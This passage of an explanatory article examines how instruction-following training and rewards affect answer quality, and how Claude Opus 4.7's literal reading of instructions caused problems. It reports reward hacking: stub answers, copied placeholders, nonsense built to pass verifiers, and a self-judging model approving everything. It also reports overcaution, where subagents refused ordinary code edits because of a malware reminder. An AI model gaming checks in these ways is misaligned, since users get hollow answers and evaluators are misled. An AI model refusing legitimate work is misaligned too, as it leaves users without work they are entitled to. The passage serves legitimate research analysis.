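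One way to estimate how much obeying a constraint lowers quality is to compare the base policy's and the trained model's responses to the same prompts. On prompts where the base policy broke a constraint and the trained model met them all, average quality fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR. Some of that fall could come from obeying the constraints that the base policy broke.

That explanation doesn't work for prompts on which both versions passed. The base policy had already obeyed the constraints on those prompts, so its rating already reflected any loss of quality from obeying them. Quality still fell by 1.26 points. The one-word answer "config" belongs to this group.

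These two figures give a rough upper limit on how much quality the model had to lose to obey the rules. Training likely did at least as much unnecessary damage on the newly passed prompts as on the others, since the newly passed prompts were probably harder. If so, the rules themselves account for at most 2.05 − 1.26 = 0.79 points, or a little under 40% of the fall on those prompts. The model could have obeyed the rules without losing the rest.

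CALIF's results suggest a smaller loss in quality. Its newly passed prompts lost only 0.28 points on average, though this varied widely between configurations (standard deviation 0.47), and those that passed both times gained 0.01. But CALIF made fewer prompts pass than IF-RLVR did, and they were probably the easier ones, so we can't infer how much quality would drop from obeying the rules that only IF-RLVR satisfied.

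A model can sometimes follow a constraint without giving a worse answer. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The base policy defined all four terms but left out the markers, and was rated 5. The IF-RLVR model used the markers but only listed the four words without defining them, and was rated 1. The CALIF model did both and was rated 6. Pyatkin and colleagues had also checked the IFBench prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint, so an answer that satisfies both should usually exist.

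Constraints can also make answers worse without any IF-RLVR, even when they don't rule out a correct answer. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and extracted constraints from its own correct answers, such as length, keywords or method. They then gave the model each problem again with five of these constraints attached. Its earlier answer already met all five, so following them should not have lowered its accuracy. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the problems the second time, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.4%, averaged over maths, code and questions that require several steps of research.

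Some of this drop would have happened without the constraints. The experiment included only problems that the model had already solved once, and a model that was lucky the first time may fail on a second try. A control used maths problems rewritten to be as long as the constrained versions, but without constraints. Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.7% of these, compared with 86.5% with constraints, so roughly half of its loss in maths came from something other than the constraints. Across the six models with this control, the constraints themselves lowered accuracy by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

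*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) also found that, without any extra training, adding formatting instructions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 6–10% across the models tested. In its most dramatic result, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93% on single maths problems to 27% on chains of three problems with a formatting rule, but the chaining itself may explain part of that fall.

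These findings weaken the frontier-model comparison as evidence of reward hacking, because models with no special training on verifiers may also answer worse when given constraints. They don't explain the drop in answer quality in the controlled experiment, which tested the same model on the same constraints before and after training. Most of that drop seems to come from the reward.

### Why hard-only training seemed to help elsewhere

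In the previous section, Zeng and colleagues trained on hard constraints alone and saw gains on FollowBench and CFBench. The two experiments have a lot in common. Both used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001, so neither group size nor a weaker leash explains the different results. They differ in several other ways:

| | Zeng and colleagues, hard-only | Yoon and colleagues, IF-RLVR |
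|---|---|---|
| Origin of constraints | Mostly properties of an existing good response | Random combinations from IFEval and IFTrain |
| Prompts | About 4,900 | 95,373 |
| Reward | 1 if all constraints pass, otherwise 0 | Share of constraints passed |
| Responses drawn in training | Up to about 0.6 million | 2.3–3.1 million |
| Model sizes | 3B to 32B | 1.7B to 8B |
| Rated answers to the request | No | Yes |

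Neither model size nor the choice of metric can fully explain why the results differ. Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.3 points on FollowBench in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, while the larger Tülu-DPO 8B lost 6.4 points in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Both papers report FollowBench scores that count responses meeting every constraint.

Training length may matter more, since Yoon and colleagues sampled about four to five times as many responses. A policy needs time to start producing stubs and then to produce them regularly. But the model in *LIFT* was already writing very short answers at step 180, while Zeng and colleagues list 600 steps in their settings. Steps can differ in size between experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

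The data seem the most likely cause. Most constraints in the dataset that Zeng and colleagues took from Peng and colleagues describe a real response, so at least one proper answer came close to meeting everything in the prompt, and a model's ordinary answers probably came close too. With IFTrain, a request for a history chapter might come with a strict limit on repeated words and several other rules. Few good answers to such prompts pass, but it is easy to find a stub that does, so the first success the policy learns from may be a stub.

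*LIFT* offers some support. It used the same 7B Qwen2.5 model family as Zeng and colleagues but trained on IFTrain, and scores on its judged benchmarks fell slightly. The team also trained on a dataset with prompts like IFTrain's but a reward that includes checks on content, and answers didn't collapse. This suggests that odd-looking prompts do little harm by themselves when the reward also depends on the answer's content.

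Zeng and colleagues' hard-only models may have lost quality too. The paper reports general tests only for its refined recipe, which keeps some soft constraints. With that recipe, Qwen2.5-7B's writing score barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.0. Nobody has published ratings of how well the hard-only models answer the request, apart from whether they meet the constraints.

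## Adding a judge of intent to the reward

CALIF protected answer quality indirectly, by keeping responses about as plausible as those the base policy would have written. A more direct approach is to add a second grader that scores whether the response does what the user wanted. That grader has to be a language model, so the reward becomes less exact. And because the grader rewards answer quality, better answers are no longer evidence of transfer from checkable rules.

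*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a grader. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the format with the word "title" inside the brackets. A model can copy that placeholder and pass, because the verifier only checks for the brackets. Qwen2.5-7B learned similar tricks in the paper's experiments. Asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capitals and with at least two parts in italics, it replied with a nonsensical sentence built around the words "ITALIC TEXT".

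### Two checks that must both pass

Guo and colleagues' reward is the product of two verdicts, each 0 or 1:

reward = constraints met × intent met

For the first verdict, scripts check the hard constraints and a language model checks the soft ones against short checklists. For the second, a language model uses a prompt called IntentCheck to judge whether the response fulfils the instruction, apparently with its strict constraints removed. This verdict is 0 if the response doesn't cover what the user asked for, is incoherent, doesn't suit the type of request or is unsafe.

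Because the reward is a product, a good answer can't make up for a broken constraint, as it sometimes could under Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed preference reward. In the vaccine example, only the clear 92-word explanation passes both checks. Its advantage rises from +1 to +1.73, while the advantage of "Practice makes perfect" falls from +1 to −0.58.

The drawback is that more groups contain no successes to learn from. Guo and colleagues therefore selected prompts by difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B wrote eight responses to each candidate prompt, and they kept the prompt if one to four of the responses passed. They revised the other prompts, often by adding constraints from IFEval's list, and tried again, ending up with 3,625 training prompts. Without the difficulty filter, the trained 7B model scored 79.1% on IFEval instead of 83.7%.

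### Trap instructions

To measure reward hacking, the team wrote trap instructions that invite known shortcuts and used simple rules to detect four patterns in the responses: copied placeholders, list entries with no content, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and section markers with no real sections. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions whose response shows at least one of these patterns. The team did not train the model on the traps, so it got no reward for avoiding them.

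| Model | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 72.6 | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without IntentCheck | 90.0 | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with IntentCheck | 83.7 | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 79.5 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained with IntentCheck | 87.4 | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 73.9 | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with IntentCheck | 80.2 | 10.2% |
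| Qwen3-8B, before training | 83.2 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with IntentCheck | 85.4 | 17.2% |

The three Qwen2.5-7B rows give the clearest evidence for IntentCheck. It cut the hack rate by 22 points but lowered the IFEval score by 6.3 points, about a third of the gain from training without it. Selecting between the two trained models by IFEval score would therefore favor the one that hacks five times as often.

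The 32B model's hack rate fell from 14.53% before training to 7.60% after training with the whole method. The paper's headline result is that IntentCheck caused this drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate IntentCheck's effect. The method did little to reduce Llama's hack rate, which was already low.

Surprisingly, the untrained 7B model falls for a quarter of the traps. Its developer may have trained it on similar rewards, or the model may sometimes copy a placeholder by mistake. The rules may also flag acceptable responses. For example, one of the team's prompts asks for at least two placeholders "such as [author]", and a response could reasonably include that one. Whatever the reason, training without IntentCheck barely changed the rate, while training with IntentCheck lowered it substantially.

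The table gives one hack rate for each trained model, but the rate could go much higher during training. The 7B model's rate peaked at 65.74% when its rewards came from scripts alone. A KL penalty with a β of 0.005 didn't prevent high hack rates in a run without IntentCheck, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the penalty is a poor safeguard. Using a model to judge the soft constraints helped only slightly, so most of the protection seems to come from asking about the request itself.

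A low hack rate still doesn't mean the answers are good. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, a question about a Python function got the one-word answer "Config", which would match none of the four patterns.

The choice of judge affected general ability more than it affected hacking. When the untrained 7B model was the judge, hacking still fell substantially, but the trained model's average on 12 general benchmarks dropped from 66.95 to 64.70. With the 32B judge, the average rose slightly, to 67.18.

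### Gains on soft constraints

The full method added about four percentage points to the share of FollowBench prompts on which each Qwen2.5 model met every constraint. Guo and colleagues also report the results by type of constraint, which most of the studies in the earlier sections didn't do.

| Constraint type | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 72.0 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
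| Situation | 77.3 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Format | 60.7 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| Mixed | 40.0 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| Content | 57.6 | 48.8 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Following examples | 4.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 52.0 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 |

Both models got better at style and at adapting to a situation, which are soft constraints. But the training prompts also contained constraints on style, situation and content, and a judge graded them, so the training rewarded these improvements. The paper has no FollowBench score for the run without IntentCheck, so IntentCheck's share of the gains is unknown.

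The 7B model got worse at content constraints, which govern what the answer covers. The percentages imply 25 prompts at each of five difficulty levels, so the drop is 11 responses out of 125. That may be chance, but it is a reason not to read the four-point average gain as a general improvement in following intent.

On WildBench, a test made of real users' requests, the 7B model's score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. Qwen2.5-32B graded the model's responses in both training and the test, so part of this gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly rather than from becoming more useful. On the conversation test MT-Bench-101, which the same judge graded, the score barely changed, from 8.39 to 8.42.

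### From one verdict to a list of criteria

A single verdict on intent gives the model no credit for getting most of an answer right. With a rubric or checklist, the reward is usually the share of criteria that the response meets. Suppose the vaccine checklist asks whether the response is within 100 words, contains "practice", explains how vaccines work, suits a six-year-old and sounds reassuring. The stub passes the first two questions. Each of the two explanations that broke a hard constraint passes four, and the clear explanation passes all five. GRPO would then assign these advantages:

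| Response | Verifier only | Verifier and IntentCheck | Checklist average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation, 92 words, has "practice" | +1 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| "Practice makes perfect." | +1 | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| Best explanation, 118 words | −1 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Good explanation, lacks "practice" | −1 | −0.58 | +0.23 |

With the checklist, the best explanation becomes more likely instead of less, although it is 18 words over the limit. A user who wanted a strict limit might object.

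Dash and colleagues, who compared judges with exact rules on the same training prompts, analyse this trade-off. If a judge's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K), compared with at most 1/4 for a single verdict. With eight questions, the maximum standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.18. But averaging also rewards incomplete responses. A response that meets nine of ten requirements gets 0.9, whereas a standard of complete success would give it 0. More questions reduce the noise but can't remove this bias. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a judge that misreads a response may misjudge several questions at once.

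In their measurements, a weak judge did better when asked about each constraint separately. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one overall verdict, it passed only 48% of the responses that met all their hard constraints. When it judged one constraint at a time, it recognised 87% of the constraints that were met. The model trained on its separate verdicts scored 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for the model trained on its overall verdicts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, overall verdicts did slightly better (85.6% against 85.0%).

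Some of the apparent errors in the overall verdicts may be judgements about what the user wanted. Dash and colleagues imagine a prompt asking for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. A judge might reject *1984* and *Brave New World* as political fiction, even though the response passes every rule. That rejection counts as a mistake under the rules, but it may be a reasonable objection given the user's intent.

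### Criteria written by a model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklist training on 130,000 real requests from WildChat. Smaller models wrote responses of varying quality to each request. Qwen2.5-72B then turned the ways a response could fail into yes-or-no questions and gave each an importance weight. The same model graded responses from 0 to 100 on each question, averaging 25 samples to reduce noise. If code could answer a question exactly, the model also wrote a program to do so, and the program's result counted for half of that question's score.

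The team used these scores to pick the better response from each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. On InFoBench, which grades responses with yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met rose by about four points, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses ordinary requests, rose by three points.

In the most useful comparison, Qwen2.5-72B still judged each response but gave it one overall score instead of using a checklist. Training on that score lowered the model's InFoBench result to 76.1% and its IFEval average from 77.3% to 75.2%, while training with checklists raised the IFEval average to 78.6%. The checklist version also had the programs, which probably helped on IFEval but are less likely to explain the eight-point difference on InFoBench. *Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, also argues for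 prompt-specific checklists over a single opaque score.

Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, gave a much better result than training with checklists on AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, but it made the model worse on FollowBench. Checklists seem to capture what the user specified better than they capture everything that makes a response appealing.

In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on every item of a checklist without doing the task. The team therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material, and suit its context. They gave this requirement the maximum weight. It is close to IntentCheck, except that its score is part of a weighted average, so a response that fails it can still earn some reward.

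He and colleagues, who built AdvancedIF, also trained on model-generated rubrics, but people wrote the prompts. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to grade responses. Its grades matched human grades with an F1 score of 0.728 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.515 for an ordinary LLM judge. Training another copy of Llama 4 Maverick to score well with this grader raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points, to 58.1%. The gain suggests that rubric training can improve a large model too, but AdvancedIF closely resembles the training data.

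### Criteria written by experts

Mehta and colleagues' ComplexConstraints is the clearest attempt to put unstated intent into a reward. An expert reads several model responses and restates what the user wants and why. The expert then writes criteria to fit that restatement, including some for needs that the prompt only implies, and a second expert reviews the result. Each training prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, and GPT-5-mini grades the responses.

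This is how the earlier request for help with Spanish can get a criterion that rules out beginner's vocabulary. A model that builds a checklist from the wording alone might well miss that criterion. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which a judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with generated ones.

| Training | Who writes the criteria | Who grades | Result closest to the training | Other tests |
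|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist feedback, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B and programs | InFoBench: 78.1 → 84.1 | Arena-Hard win rate: +3 points |
| AdvancedIF's method, Llama 4 Maverick | A model, for human-written prompts | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF: +6.7 points | After training: IFEval 90.0, MultiChallenge 40.3 |
| ComplexConstraints, Qwen3-4B | Experts | GPT-5-mini | Held-out criteria met: 57.9% → 73.4% | AdvancedIF: 28.2 → 36.6; MultiChallenge: 41.1 → 51.2 |

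After training, Qwen3-4B met nearly as many of the held-out criteria as a Qwen3 model some 60 times its size that had not received this training (73.9%). The gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, are more impressive because other teams wrote those tests. The largest gain on AdvancedIF was in obeying system prompts, from 22.5% to 34.9%.

Gains from similar training also carried over between tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Mehta and colleagues report that after GLM 4.6 was trained with expert rubrics in a simulated company's customer support system, its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its score on Toolathlon, which tests quite different jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

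The experts' contribution to the gain is less certain. Mehta and colleagues point out that their model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, compared with 6.7 for He and colleagues' model, but they treat the comparison only as suggestive, and the two teams trained very different models by different methods. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with expert-written rubrics and one with generated rubrics. Surge AI, the company behind ComplexConstraints, sells expert-written data, so it has an interest in the result.

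The 15.5-point gain on held-out criteria also covers both explicit and implicit ones. The experts labelled each criterion as one or the other, so scoring the implicit ones separately could show whether the model had become better at inferring unstated needs. The combined gain may come mostly from the model keeping better track of many stated requirements.

### From judged criteria back to checkable rules

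If instruction following is one general skill, training on judged criteria should also improve performance on rules that code can check. Peng and colleagues' run that rewarded only soft constraints raised the IFEval score by almost eight points, which supports this idea. The checklist results are weaker support because programs helped score some of the checklist questions.

Dash and colleagues trained their model on the same types of rule that IFEval tests, but with a different grader, so their larger gains on IFEval don't establish transfer from soft constraints to hard ones.

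Their mathematics results do concern a subject the model was not trained on. Besides the gain on MATH500 described earlier, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 35.7% to 40.0%, compared with 36.8% after training with exact rules. On the 2025 AIME, all the gains were around one point. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

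If these gains came from judging the content of answers as well as their form, overall verdicts should have helped too. They helped on the 2024 AIME (39.2%) but raised the MATH500 score only from 87.6% to 88.0%. Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit gives a more informative signal, an explanation that fits the MATH500 result better. The differences are so small that separating these explanations from chance would take repeated training runs.

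In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a cleaner but much smaller test of transfer to code-checked rules. They took 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, each with about seven expert criteria. They set aside a fifth of the prompts for validation and trained a 4B Qwen3 model on the rest, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The run took 50 steps, and the judging cost about $12.

The average rubric score on the 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which tends to inflate the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh responses from the original and trained models, the gain was only 0.023 and not statistically significant.

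On IFEval, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of rule, with the largest gain, 4.5 points, on punctuation. But the overall improvement could easily have been chance (p = 0.28), so it is weak evidence for transfer, though the run might have been too short to show a real effect. The rubric scores improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. Even with judged criteria, training may improve the form of an answer more readily than its content.

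### Can checkable tasks train a better judge?

The quality of the judge limits all these methods, so a way to improve judges with exact rewards would be valuable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI proposes one way in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. On tasks without an exact check, Kimi K2 also acts as a critic, using rubrics to compare its own responses in pairs. Throughout training, Moonshot updates the critic with responses to tasks that do have verifiable rewards. Moonshot claims that this grounds the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data.

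That would also be transfer from the checkable to the uncheckable, but in the critic rather than the writer. The technical report describes the step but doesn't compare critics trained with and without it, and no outside team appears to have published such a comparison. Testing the claim would require training two critics that differ only in those updates, then comparing their judgments of qualities such as tone with human judgments.

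Dash and colleagues' experiments with self-judging come closest. When one model both wrote and graded the responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model could earn more reward by judging more leniently, and it drifted towards approving everything. The team then trained the judge on examples with known labels, added recent responses, and penalised it for approving responses that had failed overall. With these changes and several verdicts per question, the IFEval score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

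Known labels can therefore help keep a self-judging model from becoming too lenient, which supports part of Moonshot's reasoning. But this test used checkable constraints, and its labels marked whether a response met each requirement. A judge could learn from them to enforce a word limit strictly and still be bad at telling whether an explanation would reassure a child.

### What the criteria leave out

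A rubric turns some of the user's intent into stated criteria and leaves the rest unmeasured. The five vaccine questions cover more than the verifier did, but none of them rules out bullet points or a list of rare side effects. A response could contain both and still pass if the judge didn't count them against its suitability or tone. If such responses passed more reliably, training would favour them for the same reason it favoured stubs under the verifier.

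Longer checklists help only as far as their writers can foresee what might go wrong. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* draws its checklists from failures in sample responses, but a model in training can produce new failures, as it did with the overviews. In a manual check of 50 instructions, those checklists scored 82% for comprehensiveness, against 74% for checklists written from the instruction alone. GPT-4o's ratings on a larger set reversed the order, with 65% and 69%, so whether a checklist is judged complete depends on the rater.

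IntentCheck and the requirement added to every checklist are meant to cover the rest with a broad question about whether the response does what the user wanted. In principle, this question leaves nothing out, but the answer depends on what the judge can infer about the user, and the judge has no criterion to check that inference against. Specific criteria are easier to grade and validate, but they cover only the intent somebody thought to write down.

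## A deployed model that reads instructions literally

In the training experiments, researchers chose the rewards and measured what changed. With a commercial model, anyone can observe the behaviour, but usually only the developer knows how training produced it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and described it as "substantially better at following instructions". Anthropic warned in the release note that old prompts could have unexpected results, because earlier models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas "Opus 4.7 takes the instructions literally". It advised users to re-tune their prompts and their harnesses, meaning the software that surrounds a model and supplies its tools and standing instructions.

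That description covers two changes. Almost anyone would consider it an improvement for a model to stop skipping instructions, but to stop reading them loosely is an improvement only if the words matched what the user wanted.

People's prompts often didn't match what they wanted, because they had written them for models that only partly followed instructions. Someone who told an older model to be brief may have got answers of middling length and been happy with them. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* gives "be brief" as an example of an instruction that the model may now follow more precisely. The guide advises writing directions once and clearly, and re-reading any saved instructions.

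Developers had also exaggerated in their prompts. The *Model Migration Guide*, a reference for moving software to newer Claude models, warns about prompts like "CRITICAL: YOU MUST use the search tool". Such a prompt makes Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, search when it doesn't need to. The guide suggests saying when the tool is useful instead. So the trend towards closer obedience began before Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* also lists more precise instruction following among that model's changes.

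In code review, a model that follows instructions more closely can look less capable. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice, warns against asking a model to find all issues and also to report only the severe ones. Suppose some code has 20 bugs, 5 of them severe. An older model finds 12 and reports them all, ignoring the second instruction, so its recall (the share of real bugs it reports) is 60%. A newer model finds 16, including all the severe ones, but reports only those 5, so its recall is 25% even though it found more bugs. Whether the lower recall is a failure depends on whether the team wanted a report of every bug or only the severe ones, and the prompt asked for both.

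Users' votes also suggest that the change had a drawback. The Product Compass, a newsletter, reported that on Arena, where people compare answers from different models, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on coding and creative writing but worse on instruction following when prompts were vague. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim of better instruction following, since a vague prompt leaves more for the model to fill in. The votes are for whole answers, though, so they may partly reflect style. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) claims that the new model handles ambiguity better than the old one, but gives no figures.

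### The malware reminder

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pass parts of a job to subagents, which are separate instances of the model. In April 2026, a user reported a problem with it on GitHub (issue 49363). Whenever Claude read a file, the software attached a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. The reminder also said that the model must refuse to improve the code. The user's project was legitimate, but three of five subagents reportedly refused to edit it.

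| What the model finds in the file | Literal reading of the reminder | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Refuse to improve it | Refuse to improve it |
| Ordinary code | Refuse to improve it | Make the edit the user asked for |

The reminder is ambiguous because it lacks an "if". Whoever wrote it presumably meant "the code" to refer to malware, but the phrase can equally refer to whatever file the model has just opened. The two readings differ only for ordinary code, which is nearly all the code that the tool's users work on.

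A careful human reader would probably work out the intended meaning. Checking for malware is pointless if the result doesn't affect what happens next, and nobody would sell a coding tool that refuses to edit any file it opens. Neither clue is in the wording of the rule, so a reader has to ask why someone would write it.

Three of the five subagents refused, and the other two made their edits. All five had received the same reminder, so the literal reading was a tendency and not something fixed in the model. Five subagents are too few to estimate how strong the tendency was, and the report doesn't include a run of the same job with an older model.

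Another user described a similar problem in Hacker News' *Regression*, a discussion of the GitHub issue. This user was generating code through Claude Managed Agents, a hosted Anthropic service. Claude would spend time and tokens checking a file, conclude that it wasn't malware, and then stop anyway because it read the reminder as forbidding it to write any code. The user paid for each of these sessions. According to the same post, Anthropic had apparently dealt with the issue after an earlier Hacker News discussion. If so, the reminder was causing problems before this report, and Opus 4.7 may not be the only cause.

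Some evidence suggests that the choice of model mattered. Bolt, a service for building websites and apps with AI, told its users that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and could then pause or fail to finish the task. Until it had a fix, the company suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or a Sonnet model. Bolt described the behaviour as a formatting issue and didn't mention a reminder, so the cause may have been different.

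Anthropic could have prevented the literal reading by making the instruction conditional, so that the model refuses to improve a file only if it is malware. One commenter on Hacker News instead proposed running the malware check separately and then returning to the conversation as it stood before the check, so that the model would edit without the reminder.

Teaching the model to look past the wording of safety rules would be riskier. Another commenter reported telling Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. This helps an honest programmer, but a dishonest one could type the same sentence. A developer who writes a prohibition may prefer a model that applies it too widely to one that narrows it whenever a user offers a reason.

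### A word limit that made the code worse

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem on complaints that Claude Code had got worse. It traces the complaints to three changes and doesn't mention the malware reminder. Two of the changes were unrelated to how the model reads instructions. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Both problems affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic fixed them before it released Opus 4.7. Complaints from that spring are therefore poor evidence about literal reading.

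In the third change, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt, under the label "Length limits", because Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. The first was "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words." (A tool call is a step in which the model acts, such as opening a file or running a test.) The second was "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

The first sentence is a hard constraint of the kind IFEval tests. The second is partly soft, because someone has to judge whether a task requires more detail. Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks, saw no regressions, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

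While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. It removed the limits on 20 April. Anthropic says the limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

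The drop fits Qi and colleagues' finding that constraints can lower accuracy even when a correct answer could meet them all. In Claude Code, the text between tool calls may also help the model. If it writes down what it learned from a failed test, it can use that note in later steps, but a 25-word limit leaves little room for such notes. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems fits this explanation, but Anthropic didn't publish a test of the explanation.

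This incident is only weak evidence that literal reading caused the loss. If it had, Opus 4.6 should have lost less than Opus 4.7, because it was supposed to read instructions more loosely, but Anthropic gives the same figure for both. The figure is rounded and comes from one evaluation, so the models could still differ modestly, but the simpler conclusion is that the limits were a bad instruction for either model.

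### No public link to verifiable rewards

There appears to be no public evidence that Claude reads instructions literally because Anthropic rewarded it for obeying checkable rules. Anthropic's release note, guides and postmortem describe the literal reading but don't trace it to any training method.

The behaviour outsiders can observe doesn't look much like the result of heavy IF-RLVR either. On IFBench, Opus 4.7 did little better than the small base model Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on such rules. If intensive training on them had made Opus 4.7 literal, it should probably have followed them better. Models trained that way also tend to give shorter answers, whereas Anthropic was trying to make Opus 4.7 write less. And the malware refusals came from a disagreement about which files a rule covered, which has little to do with skill at counting words or placing keywords.

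Verifiable rewards could still have contributed. They can take many forms besides IFBench-style constraints, and Anthropic hasn't published what it rewarded or in what proportions.

Bad wording is a better-supported explanation for the individual failures. The malware reminder lacked a condition, and the code review prompt contradicted itself. But wording can't explain why the same prompts worked better with earlier models. Those models may have inferred what the author meant, or the prompts may have had little effect on them.

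Anthropic may also have wanted this behaviour. i-SCOOP's *How to prompt Claude Opus 4.7 for sharper more predictable results* asserts that the company tuned the model for predictability. Anthropic presents literal reading as having advantages, which makes the claim plausible. This is only weak evidence of deliberate tuning, though, because companies describe the advantages of a new model's traits whether or not they planned them.

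The literalness may also have been unintended. A model that keeps better track of a long prompt will act on lines that its predecessor overlooked, including some that the prompt's author would have wanted ignored. This would explain why Anthropic described Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in such similar terms.

Anthropic says in its documentation that the next model, Opus 4.8, also interprets prompts literally, particularly at lower effort levels, where it thinks less. Working out why somebody wrote an instruction may take some reasoning, and a model that skips that reasoning has only the wording to follow. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, too, the Qwen3 models generally lost less of their ability to follow soft constraints when they could think before answering. Both observations concern how much a model thinks when it answers, so neither is evidence about which rewards it was trained on.

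Anthropic could settle much of this by giving the same ambiguous prompts to checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. If literal readings became more common only after a stage with verifiable rewards, that would be evidence that the rewards caused the change. Because a stage often trains several things at once, the company would also need to vary the reward within that stage.

### Who benefits from a literal model

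Anthropic argues that reading instructions literally makes Opus 4.8 more precise and reduces thrash. If an instruction mentions one item, the model applies it only to that item, and it doesn't guess at further requests. Suppose a developer has a program that extracts the date and total from thousands of invoices. If one prompt says to convert the dates to a standard format, the developer doesn't want the model to tidy the supplier names too, because an unrequested improvement to one invoice can break the program that reads the results.

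Literal reading also makes mistakes easier to repair. If a model follows the prompt literally, a developer who gets a bad result can look for the faulty words, change them and test again. If the model guesses what the developer meant, the same change may affect its output in ways that are hard to predict. This assumes the developer tests the prompt, which is reasonable for software that will use it many times.

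A parent who wants vaccines explained to a six-year-old will type the prompt once, without asking the model to leave out a list of rare side effects or avoid bullet points. A model that doesn't infer unstated requests could follow the prompt exactly and still produce something unfit to read aloud. The parent could add those requirements after seeing a bad answer, but a good assistant should make that unnecessary.

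A model can sometimes resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking a question. The *Model Migration Guide* contains instructions for Claude to follow when it upgrades someone's code. If the user says "migrate my codebase", Claude should ask which files to change before editing anything, because the request leaves the scope open. If the user has named a file, Claude should go ahead. The guide treats even the word "everywhere" as ambiguous, since it could mean everywhere in one folder or in the whole project.

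Asking users questions also has drawbacks. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July, Cat Wu of Anthropic said users dislike it when they ask for five parts and Claude finishes two, then asks whether to continue. Her team now writes evaluations for complaints of this kind, starting with the ones it considers most important.

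### Shorter prompts and a new Model Spec

Anthropic's first advice on Opus 4.7 was mostly to be more explicit. Its April guide for Claude Code recommends that users state their intent, constraints and criteria for success in the first message. It also recommends showing the model examples of the desired voice instead of listing things to avoid.

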